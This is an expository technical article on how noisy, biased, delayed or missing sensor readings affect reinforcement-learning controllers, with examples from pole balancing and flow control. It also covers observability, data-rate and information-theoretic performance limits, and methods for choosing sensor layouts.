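# Noisy and missing sensors in reinforcement-learning control: effects on stability and performance

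## What does a learned controller measure, and how can its measurements go wrong?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions on a machine, or more often on a simulation of one, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its parameters to raise the total score. Researchers have trained controllers this way for walking robots, drones, wind farms and the air jets that steady the flow inside an engine. The finished controller relies on sensor readings, but real sensors are noisy, and they drift and fail. A real machine also rarely has enough sensors to measure its full condition. A controller that did well in a clean simulation can therefore do badly on hardware. How badly it does depends a good deal on what goes wrong with the readings and whether the problem began before or after training.

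### A pole on a cart

A common test problem is a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) uses a version described by four numbers: the cart's position in metres, the pole's angle in radians, and the rate at which each changes. These numbers make up the *state*, the full set of quantities that determine how the system will evolve. The *observation* is the vector of sensor readings the controller receives at one time step. If each of the four numbers has a perfect sensor, the observation is the same as the state. The *action* is the push, and the *policy* is the learned function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

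After every step the controller receives a *reward*. Glossop and colleagues compute a cost that grows with the squared distance from the centred, upright position and with the effort spent, then take the exponential of minus that cost. A perfect step therefore gets a reward of 1, and a very bad one gets almost 0. The *return* is the total reward over a run, which here is at most 250 because a run lasts at most 250 steps. Most training methods discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which gives $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

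### Why noise and missing sensors create the same problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \rho_0, \gamma, T)$: the states, the actions, the probabilities $P$ of moving from one state to another under a given action, the reward function, the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the length of a run. What makes the process "Markov" is one assumption,

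$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Once the current state and action are known, earlier states and actions don't improve predictions of the future. A controller with access to the state can therefore be memoryless, using only the current observation, without performing worse.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends the tuple with a set $\Omega$ of possible observations and a probability $O(o \mid s)$ of receiving observation $o$ when the state is $s$. The physics is unchanged, but the controller receives $o$ instead of $s$.

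Duan and colleagues turn the pole task into a POMDP by removing the two speeds from the observation. Suppose the cart is at the centre and the pole is exactly upright. The pole may be swinging left or right, and the two cases call for opposite pushes. The readings are the same in both, so a memoryless policy has to respond the same way and will be wrong in one of them. In another variant, they keep the sensors but add Gaussian noise and also delay the actions. If the angle reads 0.02 radians with a typical error of 0.03, the pole may be leaning either way, and the right push again depends on which. Whether a sensor is missing or noisy, several states fit one observation, so the observations lack the Markov property even though the states have it. Earlier readings then become useful, because two successive angles reveal a speed and an average of several noisy angles is more accurate than any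 one of them.

Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, model noisy and missing readings with one formula. The observation is $x_t = (s_t + \varepsilon_t) \odot w_t$, where $s_t$ is the true state, $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise, and $w_t$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which components arrive at step $t$. Their controller acts on a *belief state*, the probability distribution over possible states given all readings and actions so far. Whether a long enough history determines the state is a separate question, which control theorists call observability.

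The distinction between MDPs and POMDPs is less sharp in practice than in theory, because a policy can control a system well without observing its full state. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that this happens in many of their simulated tasks, where the observation omits part of the simulator's internal state.

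### The forms an error can take

In the table, $x_t$ is the true value of some quantity at step $t$ and $y_t$ is the reading.

| Error | Formula | Effect on the pole's angle sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian noise | $y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$ | Readings scatter equally at every angle |
| Proportional noise | $y_t = x_t\,(1 + \tfrac{\delta}{100}\,\xi_t)$, with $\xi_t \sim N(0,1)$ | Scatter shrinks to nothing as the pole nears upright |
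| Constant bias | $y_t = x_t + \beta$ | A crooked mount shows a lean that is not there |
| Drift | $y_t = x_t + \beta_t$, for example $\beta_t = ct$ | The false lean grows during the run |
| Delay | $y_t = x_{t-n}$ | The push suits the angle of $n$ steps ago |
| Frozen reading | $y_t = x_{t_0}$ for all $t \ge t_0$ | The angle appears to stop changing |
| Zeroed reading | $y_t = 0$ | A dead sensor shows a perfectly upright pole |

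The zero in the last row is ambiguous because zero is also a valid angle, and the best one, so a controller cannot distinguish a failed sensor from success by that reading alone. Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using a special marker for missing values, but many experiments do not. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested both a sensor stuck at zero and a sensor stuck at five, a large value for those tasks.

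Terminology is loose here too. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which covers forecasting models, calls a constant offset "drift", with recorded magnitudes from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value.

How long an error lasts can matter more than how large it is. Averaging $n$ readings reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves a bias unchanged. In 2022, Glossop and colleagues trained four algorithms on a pole task without disturbances and then corrupted the observations. All four performed fairly well under white noise, and a sudden error lasting two steps did almost no harm even at very high values. A lasting offset did much more damage than white noise, and under a repeating sawtooth error the score fell quickly to zero.

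More recently, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) modeled persistent errors in a simulated farm of two wind turbines in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. They add a new Gaussian error to each reading, plus a bias that stays fixed for the whole run. The noise is 0.5 m/s for wind speed and 2 degrees for wind direction, and the biases can reach ±4 m/s and ±10 degrees. They doubt that even this is harsh enough, since engineers rarely know how a sensor's errors are correlated over time, so they also train an adversary to choose the errors deliberately.

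### Before training or after it

Papers use "robustness to sensor noise" to describe at least four different kinds of experiment, and a result from one kind does not apply to the others.

Some researchers add noise only after training, which shows how well a policy trained on perfect readings tolerates imperfect ones. In *Hypersonic Flow Control*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) trained a policy on exact pressures from 100 points in the air intake of a simulated Mach 5 engine, then ran it with 5% and 10% proportional noise.

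Other studies add noise during training as well as in tests, which shows whether a good policy can be learned under that noise. Results vary widely. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a vehicle controller trained with noise of 0.02 kept its accuracy in tests up to that level and degraded sharply only beyond 0.05. In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025), an agent with all 64 sensors still learned to stabilise its system at 5% noise, but learning failed at 10% or more. Earlier, Glossop and colleagues found that almost any observation noise during training brought the score on the pole task close to zero. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also train and evaluate their policies under the same faults, so the large losses they report from frozen and zeroed sensors persisted despite training with those faults.

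A third kind of study removes sensors before training. Mondal and Jagtap trained a new policy on only 15 of their 100 pressure points, and it still kept the intake working, though with more oscillation than before. This is evidence about how much information the 15 sensors contain, but it doesn't show what the original policy would do if 85 of its inputs failed in flight.

*Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) trained policies on complete observations, then blanked whole observations at random. A policy with memory kept more of its performance than one without. Moving a sensor can also reduce performance. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026), ordinary policies trained on one sensor layout typically did poorly on a shifted one unless retrained.

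Raffin and colleagues corrupted a single sensor in simulated walking and swimming tasks, and the performance of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, fell rapidly. When they trained SAC with noise on that same sensor, most of the performance loss disappeared, and they conclude that the new policy had learned to disregard the sensor. So the original policy depended on a sensor that the task hardly needed. Removing the sensor and retraining would probably have shown only that the task could be done without it.

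### What "10% noise" means

A noise level given as a percentage means very little until one knows what it is a percentage of. Suppose a pressure sensor's reading averages 100 and swings by 2 around that average as the flow changes. The controller can use only the swing. If the noise is 5% of the reading, its standard deviation is 5. The *signal-to-noise ratio*, the size of the meaningful variation divided by the standard deviation of the noise, is then 2/5 = 0.4. Subtracting the average of 100 before the reading enters the network doesn't help, because the noise stays at 5. If the noise were instead 5% of the swing, its standard deviation would be 0.1 and the ratio would be 20, which is fifty times higher.

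Both conventions are in use. Mondal and Jagtap scale noise to the reading itself, so the severity of their 10% depends on how much the pressure varies at each point. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) scales it to the variation. Its controller for the flow past a cylinder reads one lift signal with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the noise added to it is up to 0.10, or 59% of that deviation. The noise reduced the benefit of control by 0.20 percentage points, or about a twentieth. Although 59% is a larger figure than 10%, the ratio of variation to noise is still about 1.7, four times better than in the pressure example.

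The meaning of a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels depends on what counts as the signal. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) sets its baseline noise at 35 dB relative to the largest physical value of each channel, which gives a standard deviation of 1.8% of that maximum. If the maximum of the pressure sensor above were 200, the noise would be about 3.6, and the ratio between the noise and the useful swing would be below 0.6.

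Physical units are better for describing noise, provided the signal's range is also given. In Quick and colleagues' simulated wind farm, the wind-speed noise of 0.5 m/s is under 2% of the sensor's 0–30 m/s scale and about 8% of a typical reading. But the incoming wind in the simulations varies only between 6 and 7 m/s, so the noise is half of the range of wind speeds the controller might need to distinguish.

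Differences in sensor layout also make studies harder to compare. In *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*, Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026) criticize flow-control studies for differing in sensor placement, physical settings and evaluation procedure all at once. To address this, they offer a common benchmark suite with fixed sensor layouts.

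### Measures of harm, and how they disagree

The usual measure is the drop in average return, which can favour the wrong controller. For example, one policy might balance the pole perfectly in nine runs out of ten, for 250 points each, and let it fall after ten steps in the other, for a mean return of 226. A second policy might wobble constantly, earning 0.85 per step, but never let the pole fall, for a mean of 212.5. The second is plainly better by *success rate*, the share of runs that meet the goal. Dividing each return by the length of the run, as Glossop and colleagues do, can obscure this difference further, because ten good steps followed by a fall score nearly as well as 250 good steps.

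Return can also change even if the system behaves the same way. Mondal and Jagtap's reward is a penalty equal to the norm of the list of pressure errors. If the norm is Euclidean and every error equals $e$, the penalty is $10e$ with 100 sensors and $3.9e$ with 15. Mondal and Jagtap warn of this effect. In their noise tests, the policy still succeeded in preventing "unstart", the event in which the shock waves leave the intake and the engine loses its air supply, at 10% noise, but the pressure and mass flow oscillated violently in the hardest case.

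*Loss of stability* can mean simply that a pole falls over, or, more exactly, that two runs that start almost identically separate exponentially. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures the rate of that separation, and a positive value means that small errors grow. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed it for trained policies on several simulated tasks. On pole balancing, policies from SAC had negative exponents. Policies from Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, had positive exponents but still earned high rewards. The system never settled, but it kept circling within a region where the reward was good, so a table of returns would not have shown the difference in stability.

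*Action jitter*, the rapid back-and-forth of commands, is the harm that is hardest to detect from return. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures it as the average frequency of the command signal, weighted by amplitude, so a higher score means a rougher signal. Roughness can change with almost no change in return. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), a change to training cut a simulated walker's roughness score from 0.836 to 0.715 while its return went from 4467 to 4419, well within the usual scatter. Performance can also improve as actions get rougher. For the humanoid robot controller in *Athena-WBC* (2026), training without smoothness penalties improved the tracking of reference movements but raised the rate of change of the actions from 0.54 to 1.46.

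In simulation, jittery commands often don't reduce performance. Raffin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with SAC in a simulator that left out the dynamics of the motors, and it ran at 0.81 m/s, compared with 0.55 m/s for a simple rhythm generator that used no sensors. On the real robot, the rhythm generator reached 0.36 m/s. The motors could not turn the SAC policy's rapid commands into useful motion, and it reached only 0.04 m/s.

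## How much must sensors reveal for a task to be possible?

A learned controller can fail because its sensors reveal too little, or because training never found a policy that uses their readings well. More training can help only with the second problem, so it is useful to know how much information a task requires. Full knowledge of the state is always enough, but many tasks need far less. For example, a car's state includes its fuel level, but a controller doesn't need to know the fuel level to keep the car in its lane.

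### Working out the state from a few readings

For linear systems, control theorists have an exact test of whether a history of readings determines the state. Write the system as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state (a list of $n$ numbers), $u_t$ is the action and $y_t$ is the observation. The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves on its own, $B$ how actions change it, and $C$ what the sensors measure. The controller knows its own actions and can subtract their effect, which leaves the readings $Cx_0$, $CAx_0$, $CA^2x_0$ and so on. Stacking these matrices gives the observability matrix

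$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The system is observable exactly when $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, meaning that $n$ of its rows are independent. Later readings add no new independent rows.

The choice of sensor can matter more than the number of sensors. For example, the state of a mass moving on a line is its position and velocity. Each step adds the velocity to the position and keeps the velocity constant, so $A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. A position sensor has $C = (1 \;\; 0)$ and $CA = (1 \;\; 1)$. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2, and the difference between two consecutive readings is the velocity. A velocity sensor has $C = (0 \;\; 1)$ and $CA = (0 \;\; 1)$, so the rank is 1. The starting position never affects its readings, and adding more velocity sensors would not reveal it.

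Whether the low rank matters depends on the task. The velocity sensor is enough for a memoryless policy to stop the mass, but not for a controller to stop it at a marked position.

High rank doesn't guarantee easy control either, because the test applies to controllers that remember their readings. Suppose a memoryless policy sets the change in velocity to $-k$ times the measured position. The closed loop then has eigenvalues $1 \pm \sqrt{-k}$. For every nonzero $k$, at least one has magnitude greater than 1, so the mass moves further and further from the mark even though the system is observable. The test also doesn't account for noise. If position readings have an independent error of 1 cm and arrive every hundredth of a second, the velocity computed from two of them has an error of about 1.4 metres per second, even though the rank is still 2.

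### Bits per step

The data-rate theorem gives a minimum amount of information for keeping a system stable. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $A$ are the factors by which different patterns of deviation grow or shrink at each step. If the controller receives $R$ bits per step, stabilising the system requires

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|.$$

Deviations that shrink on their own require no sensor information. For a single unstable eigenvalue of 1.2, which means a deviation grows by 20% per step, the sensors must supply at least $\log_2 1.2 = 0.263$ bits per step.

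The limit arises because the controller's uncertainty grows at every step, and measurements must reduce it at least as fast. Suppose the controller knows that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval. Each step stretches the interval by a factor of 1.2, and each bit can halve it. With one bit every three steps, the interval grows by a factor of $1.2^3 = 1.73$ and then halves, so it shrinks overall. With one bit every four steps, it grows by a factor of 2.07 before it halves, so it slowly widens and the controller loses track of the deviation. These schedules supply 0.33 and 0.25 bits per step, which are above and below the limit respectively.

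*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that this version of the theorem applies to noise-free linear systems with a noiseless digital link. For a nonlinear system, the same sum, computed from the linearised system, gives the minimum data rate for holding the system at an equilibrium point. It does not necessarily give the minimum rate for keeping the system within a region or stabilising it from any starting state. The theorem also assumes a known model, and *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) considers models with uncertain parameters.

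For reinforcement learning, the more important assumption is that an encoder has access to the state and sends the most useful bits. Most sensors can't do this. A camera may deliver millions of bits per frame that contain no information about the motion that needs correcting.

A system stabilized at the minimum rate can also be poorly controlled. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) study the system $X_{n+1} = aX_n + Z_n - U_n$, where $Z_n$ is a random disturbance. The controller receives one of $M$ possible messages at each step. They prove that $M = \lfloor a \rfloor + 1$ messages are necessary and sufficient to stabilize the system. For $a = 1.2$, that is two messages, or one bit per step. The figure of 0.263 bits can be reached only as an average, with messages of varying length.

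If the disturbance never exceeds $B$, the one bit can be the sign of the deviation. The controller pushes back by a fixed amount for that step, and the deviation settles within $B/(1 - a/2)$. This is $2.5B$ for $a = 1.2$ but $20B$ for $a = 1.9$, whereas a controller with perfect readings would keep the deviation within $B$ in both cases. If the disturbances are unbounded, the controller needs to check occasionally whether the state has left the expected range and, if it has, search over ever larger ranges.

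Noise in the link weakens the guarantee further. The link's capacity must still be at least $\log_2 \lambda$, but *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that over many noisy channels the size of the state has at best a power-law tail. Very large deviations, though rare, are then far more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

An ordinary noisy sensor sends a continuous signal, so the limit applies to the information in its readings rather than the number of bits it transmits. *Stabilization of Linear Systems Over Gaussian Networks* (2013) proves a version of this limit. For example, suppose a system has one eigenvalue of 1.2, the sensor noise has variance $N$, and the controller's error in predicting the state just before a reading has variance $P$. The best use of the reading reduces the error variance to $PN/(P+N)$, and the next step multiplies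 it by $1.2^2 = 1.44$. Setting the result equal to $P$ gives $P = 0.44N$, so even without any disturbance, the standard deviation of the prediction error stays at about 0.66 times that of the sensor noise. Each reading then supplies $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + P/N) = 0.263$ bits, exactly the minimum required.

So in a linear system, fixed sensor noise never makes stability impossible. If the error grows, the next readings become more informative, and the error levels off once they are informative enough to control the system. Real machines, however, can only correct errors up to a certain size. If a pole leans too far, the cart's motor is too weak to right it, and the noise level at which that happens depends on the machine as well as on the eigenvalue.

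### A limit on reward

Most tasks require more than stability. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives an upper limit on the expected reward of any policy that uses a given sensor, even one with unlimited memory and computing power.

They begin with a single decision and a reward between 0 and 1. Let $R^\perp$ be the best expected reward without looking at the sensor at all, which means choosing one action and always taking it. Let $I(o;s)$ be the mutual information between observation and state, the average amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the state. The third ingredient is a distance between two probabilities,

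$$d(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The best achievable reward $R^\star$ then satisfies

$$R^\star \;\le\; \max\{\,p \in [0,1] : d(p \,\|\, R^\perp) \le I(o;s)\,\}.$$

Majumdar and colleagues call the right-hand side the *task-relevant information potential*. It is high if the task is easy without sensing or the sensor is informative.

The limit comes from comparing the real situation with one where the readings are scrambled so that they have no connection to the state. With scrambled readings, no policy can earn more than $R^\perp$. The statistical distance between the two situations is exactly $I(o;s)$, and their expected rewards can differ only as much as that distance allows. This is a generalised form of Fano's inequality from information theory, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a signal from a noisy observation. Majumdar and colleagues tighten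 earlier versions by solving for the largest $p$ numerically. They also allow other measures of distance, some of which give lower limits.

The method can give an exact limit, but the limit can be too high when the sensor reveals information irrelevant to the task. For example, a robot must choose the left or right door, each correct half the time, for a reward of 1. Its sensor indicates the correct door 90% of the time. Here $R^\perp = 0.5$, the sensor supplies 0.531 bits, and the limit is exactly 0.9, which the robot can reach by following the sensor. If the state also includes the colour of the doors, red or blue with equal probability, and the sensor reports it, the information rises to 1.531 bits and the limit to 1, although the robot still can't do better than 0.9. This happens because the information term counts everything the sensor reveals about the state, useful or not, and the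 task affects the formula only through $R^\perp$. Leaving colour out of the state repairs the limit here, but in a complicated system it may be hard to know what to leave out.

For tasks with several steps, the calculation runs backwards from the end. At each step, it adds the best reward a blind action can earn now to the limit already found for the remaining steps. It then divides the sum by the number of steps left, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, and applies the one-step formula. It has to do this for every possible sequence of earlier actions, and nine actions over five steps give 59,049 complete sequences.

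Majumdar and colleagues test the method on three problems. In the first, a robot on a row of five cells has five steps to reach a goal without entering lava. Moving left, right, right reaches the goal from every starting cell and earns 3.425 on average without any sensing. With a sensor that reports cells at random, the computed upper limit on average reward is 3.5, only about 2% above that achievable 3.425. For more accurate sensors, they compare the limit with the exact optimum, which took about 20 seconds per noise level to find, against 0.2 seconds for the limit.

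In the second problem, a robot has to stay under a falling ball that is equally likely to drift left or right, so no fixed sequence of actions works well. At noise scale 1, the sensor's standard error for horizontal position is 0.5 m, and the robot earns no reward when it is 0.5 m off. A conventional controller with a noiseless sensor earned more than the reward limit for noise scale 1, which proves that the noisy sensor is worse for this task with any policy.

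In the third problem, a robot faces six randomly placed cylinders and picks one of ten paths using distance measurements along a fan of rays. The reward is the probability of avoiding a collision. With 5 rays, the limit is 0.79 (at 95% confidence, because the calculation uses sampling). A trained neural network with 50 rays reached about 0.86, which no controller with the 5-ray sensor can match. In another comparison, a network whose sensor had a range of 1.5 m exceeded the limit for a range of 0.9 m. The networks always stayed below the limit for their own sensor, but it is unclear how much of that gap better training could close, because the limit may be higher than any controller can reach.

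### Information under good control

One reason for the overestimate is that the calculation measures information in an uncontrolled system. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the uncontrolled state varies with a standard deviation of 10, a reading supplies about 3.3 bits. If a good controller keeps the state within a standard deviation of 1, the same sensor supplies only 0.5 bits. The method of Majumdar and colleagues uses the larger figure, so its overestimate grows as feedback control improves.

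Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, address this problem. They work with costs instead of rewards, so their result is a minimum cost that no controller can beat. Let $P$ describe the real closed loop and $Q$ a version with readings unrelated to the state. For any cost $J$ and any $\beta > 0$, the Gibbs variational principle gives

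$$\mathbb{E}_P[J] \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{-\beta J}\right] - \frac{1}{\beta} D(P \,\|\, Q).$$

The first term describes how well a blind controller could do. The second subtracts an allowance for information, since the distance $D(P\|Q)$ reduces to the mutual information between state and reading, summed over time. One then picks the $\beta$ that gives the highest minimum. Costs no longer need an upper limit, and actions can be continuous. The older bound is a special case of the new one, which is never looser.

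The main improvement comes from a further step, which uses the fact that cost and information constrain each other. Suppose a controller achieves cost $J$. A low cost means that the state stays close to its target, which limits how much the sensor can reveal, and with that limit on information the cost must be at least $\Phi(J)$. No controller can therefore achieve a cost $J$ for which $\Phi(J)$ is larger than $J$. Because $\Phi$ falls as $J$ rises, the two are equal at exactly one value of $J$, which is a lower bound on the cost of any controller.

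Pacelli and Theodorou first test the bound on a one-dimensional linear system whose optimal cost is known exactly. It reaches over half the optimal cost at a sensor noise of about 2 and over 80% at about 10. They describe this as good performance at moderate noise, but the bound is tight mainly where the sensor is almost useless. Without control, the state has a standard deviation of only about 0.32, so a noise of 2 is more than six times the signal. Even perfect use of such readings could lower the cost by only about 16%.

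Their second test is a car that moves at constant speed around a figure eight and measures its position but not its heading. With position noise of 0.1, the new bound is about 10% of a standard controller's cost, so the best possible cost could be anywhere from about 10% to 100% of that controller's. Without the self-consistency step, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. The bound is still loose partly because it adds up the information in each reading separately. Two successive readings of a slowly moving car contain much of the same information, but the bound counts both in full. The calculation for the car also relies on a constant estimated from samples, so its guarantee is only approximate.

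### Sensors that report actions instead of states

Another approach starts with the decision the controller has to make. In *Towards Task-Level Planning*, Erdmann (1992) considers a point that must move into a small disk on a plane. A position sensor with an error larger than the disk works well from far away, but near the disk the controller can no longer determine which side the point is on. A beacon in the disk that gives only the direction to the point works better, because the controller never needs the distance and an error of a few degrees does little harm at close range.

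The task does not require even the exact direction. Suppose the actual velocity can differ from the commanded one by up to 25%. A command to move left still brings the point closer to the disk whenever the point's direction from the disk is within about 75 degrees of due right. Erdmann calls such a region a *cone of progress*. Four overlapping cones, one for each compass direction, cover the whole plane, so the controller only needs to know which quarter the point is in. That takes two bits, and the direction reading can be wrong by up to 30 degrees, but the path is longer than with an exact reading.

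Erdmann turned this into a general method, described in full in *Understanding Action and Sensing by Designing Action-Based Sensors* (1995). The designer plans backwards from the goal as if sensing were perfect, records where each action makes progress, and then builds a sensor that identifies at least one such action in every state.

McFassel and Shell (2020), in *Every Action-Based Sensor*, found that Erdmann's recipe misses some sensors because planning backwards produces only the fastest plan. In their example, a robot that senses brightness and a nearby landmark has to cross a building with seven regions, two of which look identical to it. The fastest plan requires different actions in those two regions, so the recipe would reject this pair of sensors. A longer, Z-shaped route uses the same action in both regions and reaches the goal with these sensors.

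McFassel and Shell's algorithm, CLIP, can also start from plans that mix several routes. Some of these plans contain what they call a crossover, in which one route visits region D before E and another visits E before D, so no single ranking of the regions can describe progress along both. CLIP removes conflicting choices in every possible way and derives a sensor from each plan that still reaches the goal. The result is complete only for memoryless sensors in finite, fully known worlds. A robot that remembers which route it chose can follow the mixed plan unchanged.

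### What the limits are good for

These results are most useful for ruling sensors out. If a robot must avoid collisions 85% of the time, the 5-ray sensor is inadequate, and a larger network or longer training won't change that. When the limit is above the target, the sensor may still be inadequate, because the best achievable performance may be lower than the limit. Researchers usually show that a sensor is good enough by training a policy that works with it, as Mondal and Jagtap did when they controlled an engine intake with 15 pressure points.

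Calculating the limits is also hard for realistic systems. Both reward and cost bounds require a correct statistical model of the sensor, and the multi-step method of Majumdar and colleagues must enumerate sequences of actions. Their obstacle problem has a 12-dimensional state and a single decision, whereas a simulated fluid flow can have many thousands of variables and runs for hundreds of steps. Engineers choosing among many sensor layouts need methods that require less computation.

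A good policy can be hard to find even when it is proven to exist. According to Erdmann's survey of planning problems, finding a strategy with perfect sensing takes polynomial time. With imperfect sensing, even the discrete version is in PSPACE, a class that includes problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Reinforcement learning also faces this difficulty. The pole experiments of Glossop and colleagues may be an example, since training under white noise failed to find policies that tolerate it fairly well, although such policies exist.

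## How are the sensors worth keeping chosen?

Fifteen candidate positions allow 3,003 layouts of five sensors. Training one policy for the flow past a cylinder took about ten hours on four processor cores in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (Paris, Beneddine and Dandois, 2020). At that speed, training a policy for every layout would take more than three years. Researchers therefore use methods that need less computation. Some pick the sensors that best reconstruct the state, while others start from a controller and keep the sensors that matter to its actions or its return. The two approaches can select different sensors from the same candidates.

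### Sensors that reconstruct the state

Choosing sensors for reconstruction requires recordings of the full state, usually from a simulation. Let each column of a matrix $X$ hold one moment of the recording, with one row for each of $n$ candidate measurements, and subtract each row's average. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors this matrix as

$$X = \Psi \Sigma V^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each column of $\Psi$ is a pattern across the candidate positions. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ gives the patterns' strengths in the recording, in decreasing order, and $V$ describes how each varies over time. Fluid dynamicists call this proper orthogonal decomposition (POD). If the first $r$ patterns account for nearly all the variation, any recorded state is close to $\Psi_r a$, where $\Psi_r$ holds those patterns and $a$ is a list of $r$ amplitudes.

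With $r$ sensors, the readings are $y = Cx$, where each row of $C$ has a single 1 that marks a sensor's position. The reconstructed state is then

$$\hat x = \Psi_r\,(C\Psi_r)^{-1} y.$$

If two sensors respond to the patterns in nearly the same way, $C\Psi_r$ is almost impossible to invert, and small errors in $y$ become large errors in $\hat x$. The sensors should therefore respond strongly to the patterns, but in different ways. QR factorisation with column pivoting finds such a set by writing

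$$\Psi_r^{\mathsf T} P = QR,$$

where $Q$ is orthogonal, $R$ is upper triangular and $P$ reorders the candidate positions. The first $r$ positions in the new order become the sensors. The algorithm begins with the longest column of $\Psi_r^{\mathsf T}$, which belongs to the position where the patterns are strongest overall. It subtracts from every other column the part that points in the same direction, then picks the longest of the remainders, and so on.

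For example, suppose there are six positions and two patterns. The first pattern has size 0.8 at position A, 0.6 at position B and zero elsewhere. The second has size 0.5 at each of the other four positions. The algorithm picks A first, then subtracts A's direction from the remaining columns. This reduces B's column from 0.6 to zero, because B would only repeat A's reading. The second sensor therefore goes to one of the other four positions, even though their columns were shorter than B's before the subtraction.

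This method takes very little computation. With $m$ recorded moments, fewer than $n$, the SVD takes on the order of $nm^2$ operations and the pivoting $nr^2$, and there is no policy to train. The algorithm picks one position at a time and does not revise earlier choices, so it may miss a better set.

### Why good reconstruction can give poor control

Suppose the first pattern in the example varies with a standard deviation of 10 but has no effect on the reward, while the second varies with a standard deviation of 1 and is the one the controller must suppress. If there is money for only one sensor, the method keeps the first pattern and puts the sensor at A. That sensor gives the controller no useful information, even though the reconstruction captures 99% of the variance. The controller needs only the remaining 1%, which a sensor at one of the last four positions would capture.

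For linear systems with quadratic costs, control theory gives the exact difference between the two aims. Let the best action with full knowledge of the state be $u = -Kx$. A controller with fewer sensors applies $K$ to an estimate $\hat x$ instead, with error $e = x - \hat x$. If the estimate is the best one the readings allow, the average extra cost per step is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Ke)^{\mathsf T} M\,(Ke)\big],$$

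where $M$ depends on the dynamics and the costs but not on the sensors. Reconstruction instead minimises $\mathbb{E}[e^{\mathsf T}e]$, which counts every error equally. With a single actuator, $Ke$ is just one number, the error in the action, and errors in the state that don't change the action cost nothing.

Choosing sensors for reconstruction still has advantages. The same sensors remain useful if the task changes, and engineers may want to monitor the whole system. If the strongest patterns are also the ones the controller must suppress, the best sensor positions for reconstruction and control may be much the same.

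The recordings used to choose sensors often come from an uncontrolled system, but a good controller changes which states occur. In the simulation of Paris and colleagues, the uncontrolled flow sheds vortices from alternate sides of the cylinder at a dimensionless frequency of 0.18. Their policy suppresses most of this shedding. The region of slow, recirculating flow behind the cylinder becomes more than 2.5 times longer, and the remaining oscillations have frequencies of about 0.11 and 0.14 and are strongest near the end of that region. Sensors placed to measure the original vortices could measure these oscillations poorly. Recording a controlled system would help, but the recording also needs to include the transition out of full vortex shedding, because the controller has to handle it too.

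*Reinforcement-learning-based control of convectively-unstable flows* (Xu and Zhang, 2022) reviews earlier work on placing sensors in fluid flows. One rule of thumb is to put sensors where the most unstable pattern is largest. This can work for flows that oscillate in place, such as a cylinder's wake, but it doesn't predict the best positions in flows that amplify disturbances while carrying them downstream. Control theorists have better methods for these flows, some of which choose sensors and actuators together to minimise the cost of control. But these methods need an explicit model of the flow, which model-free reinforcement learning doesn't use.

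### Closing sensors one by one during training

Paris and colleagues ask which sensors a trained policy can lose without changing its actions, instead of using reconstruction. They simulate two-dimensional flow past a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 120, low enough for the vortices to form a regular pattern. Two jets, at the top and bottom of the cylinder, blow and suck by equal amounts. The candidate sensors measure pressure at 15 points in the wake, arranged in three rows along the flow, with the middle row on the centreline.

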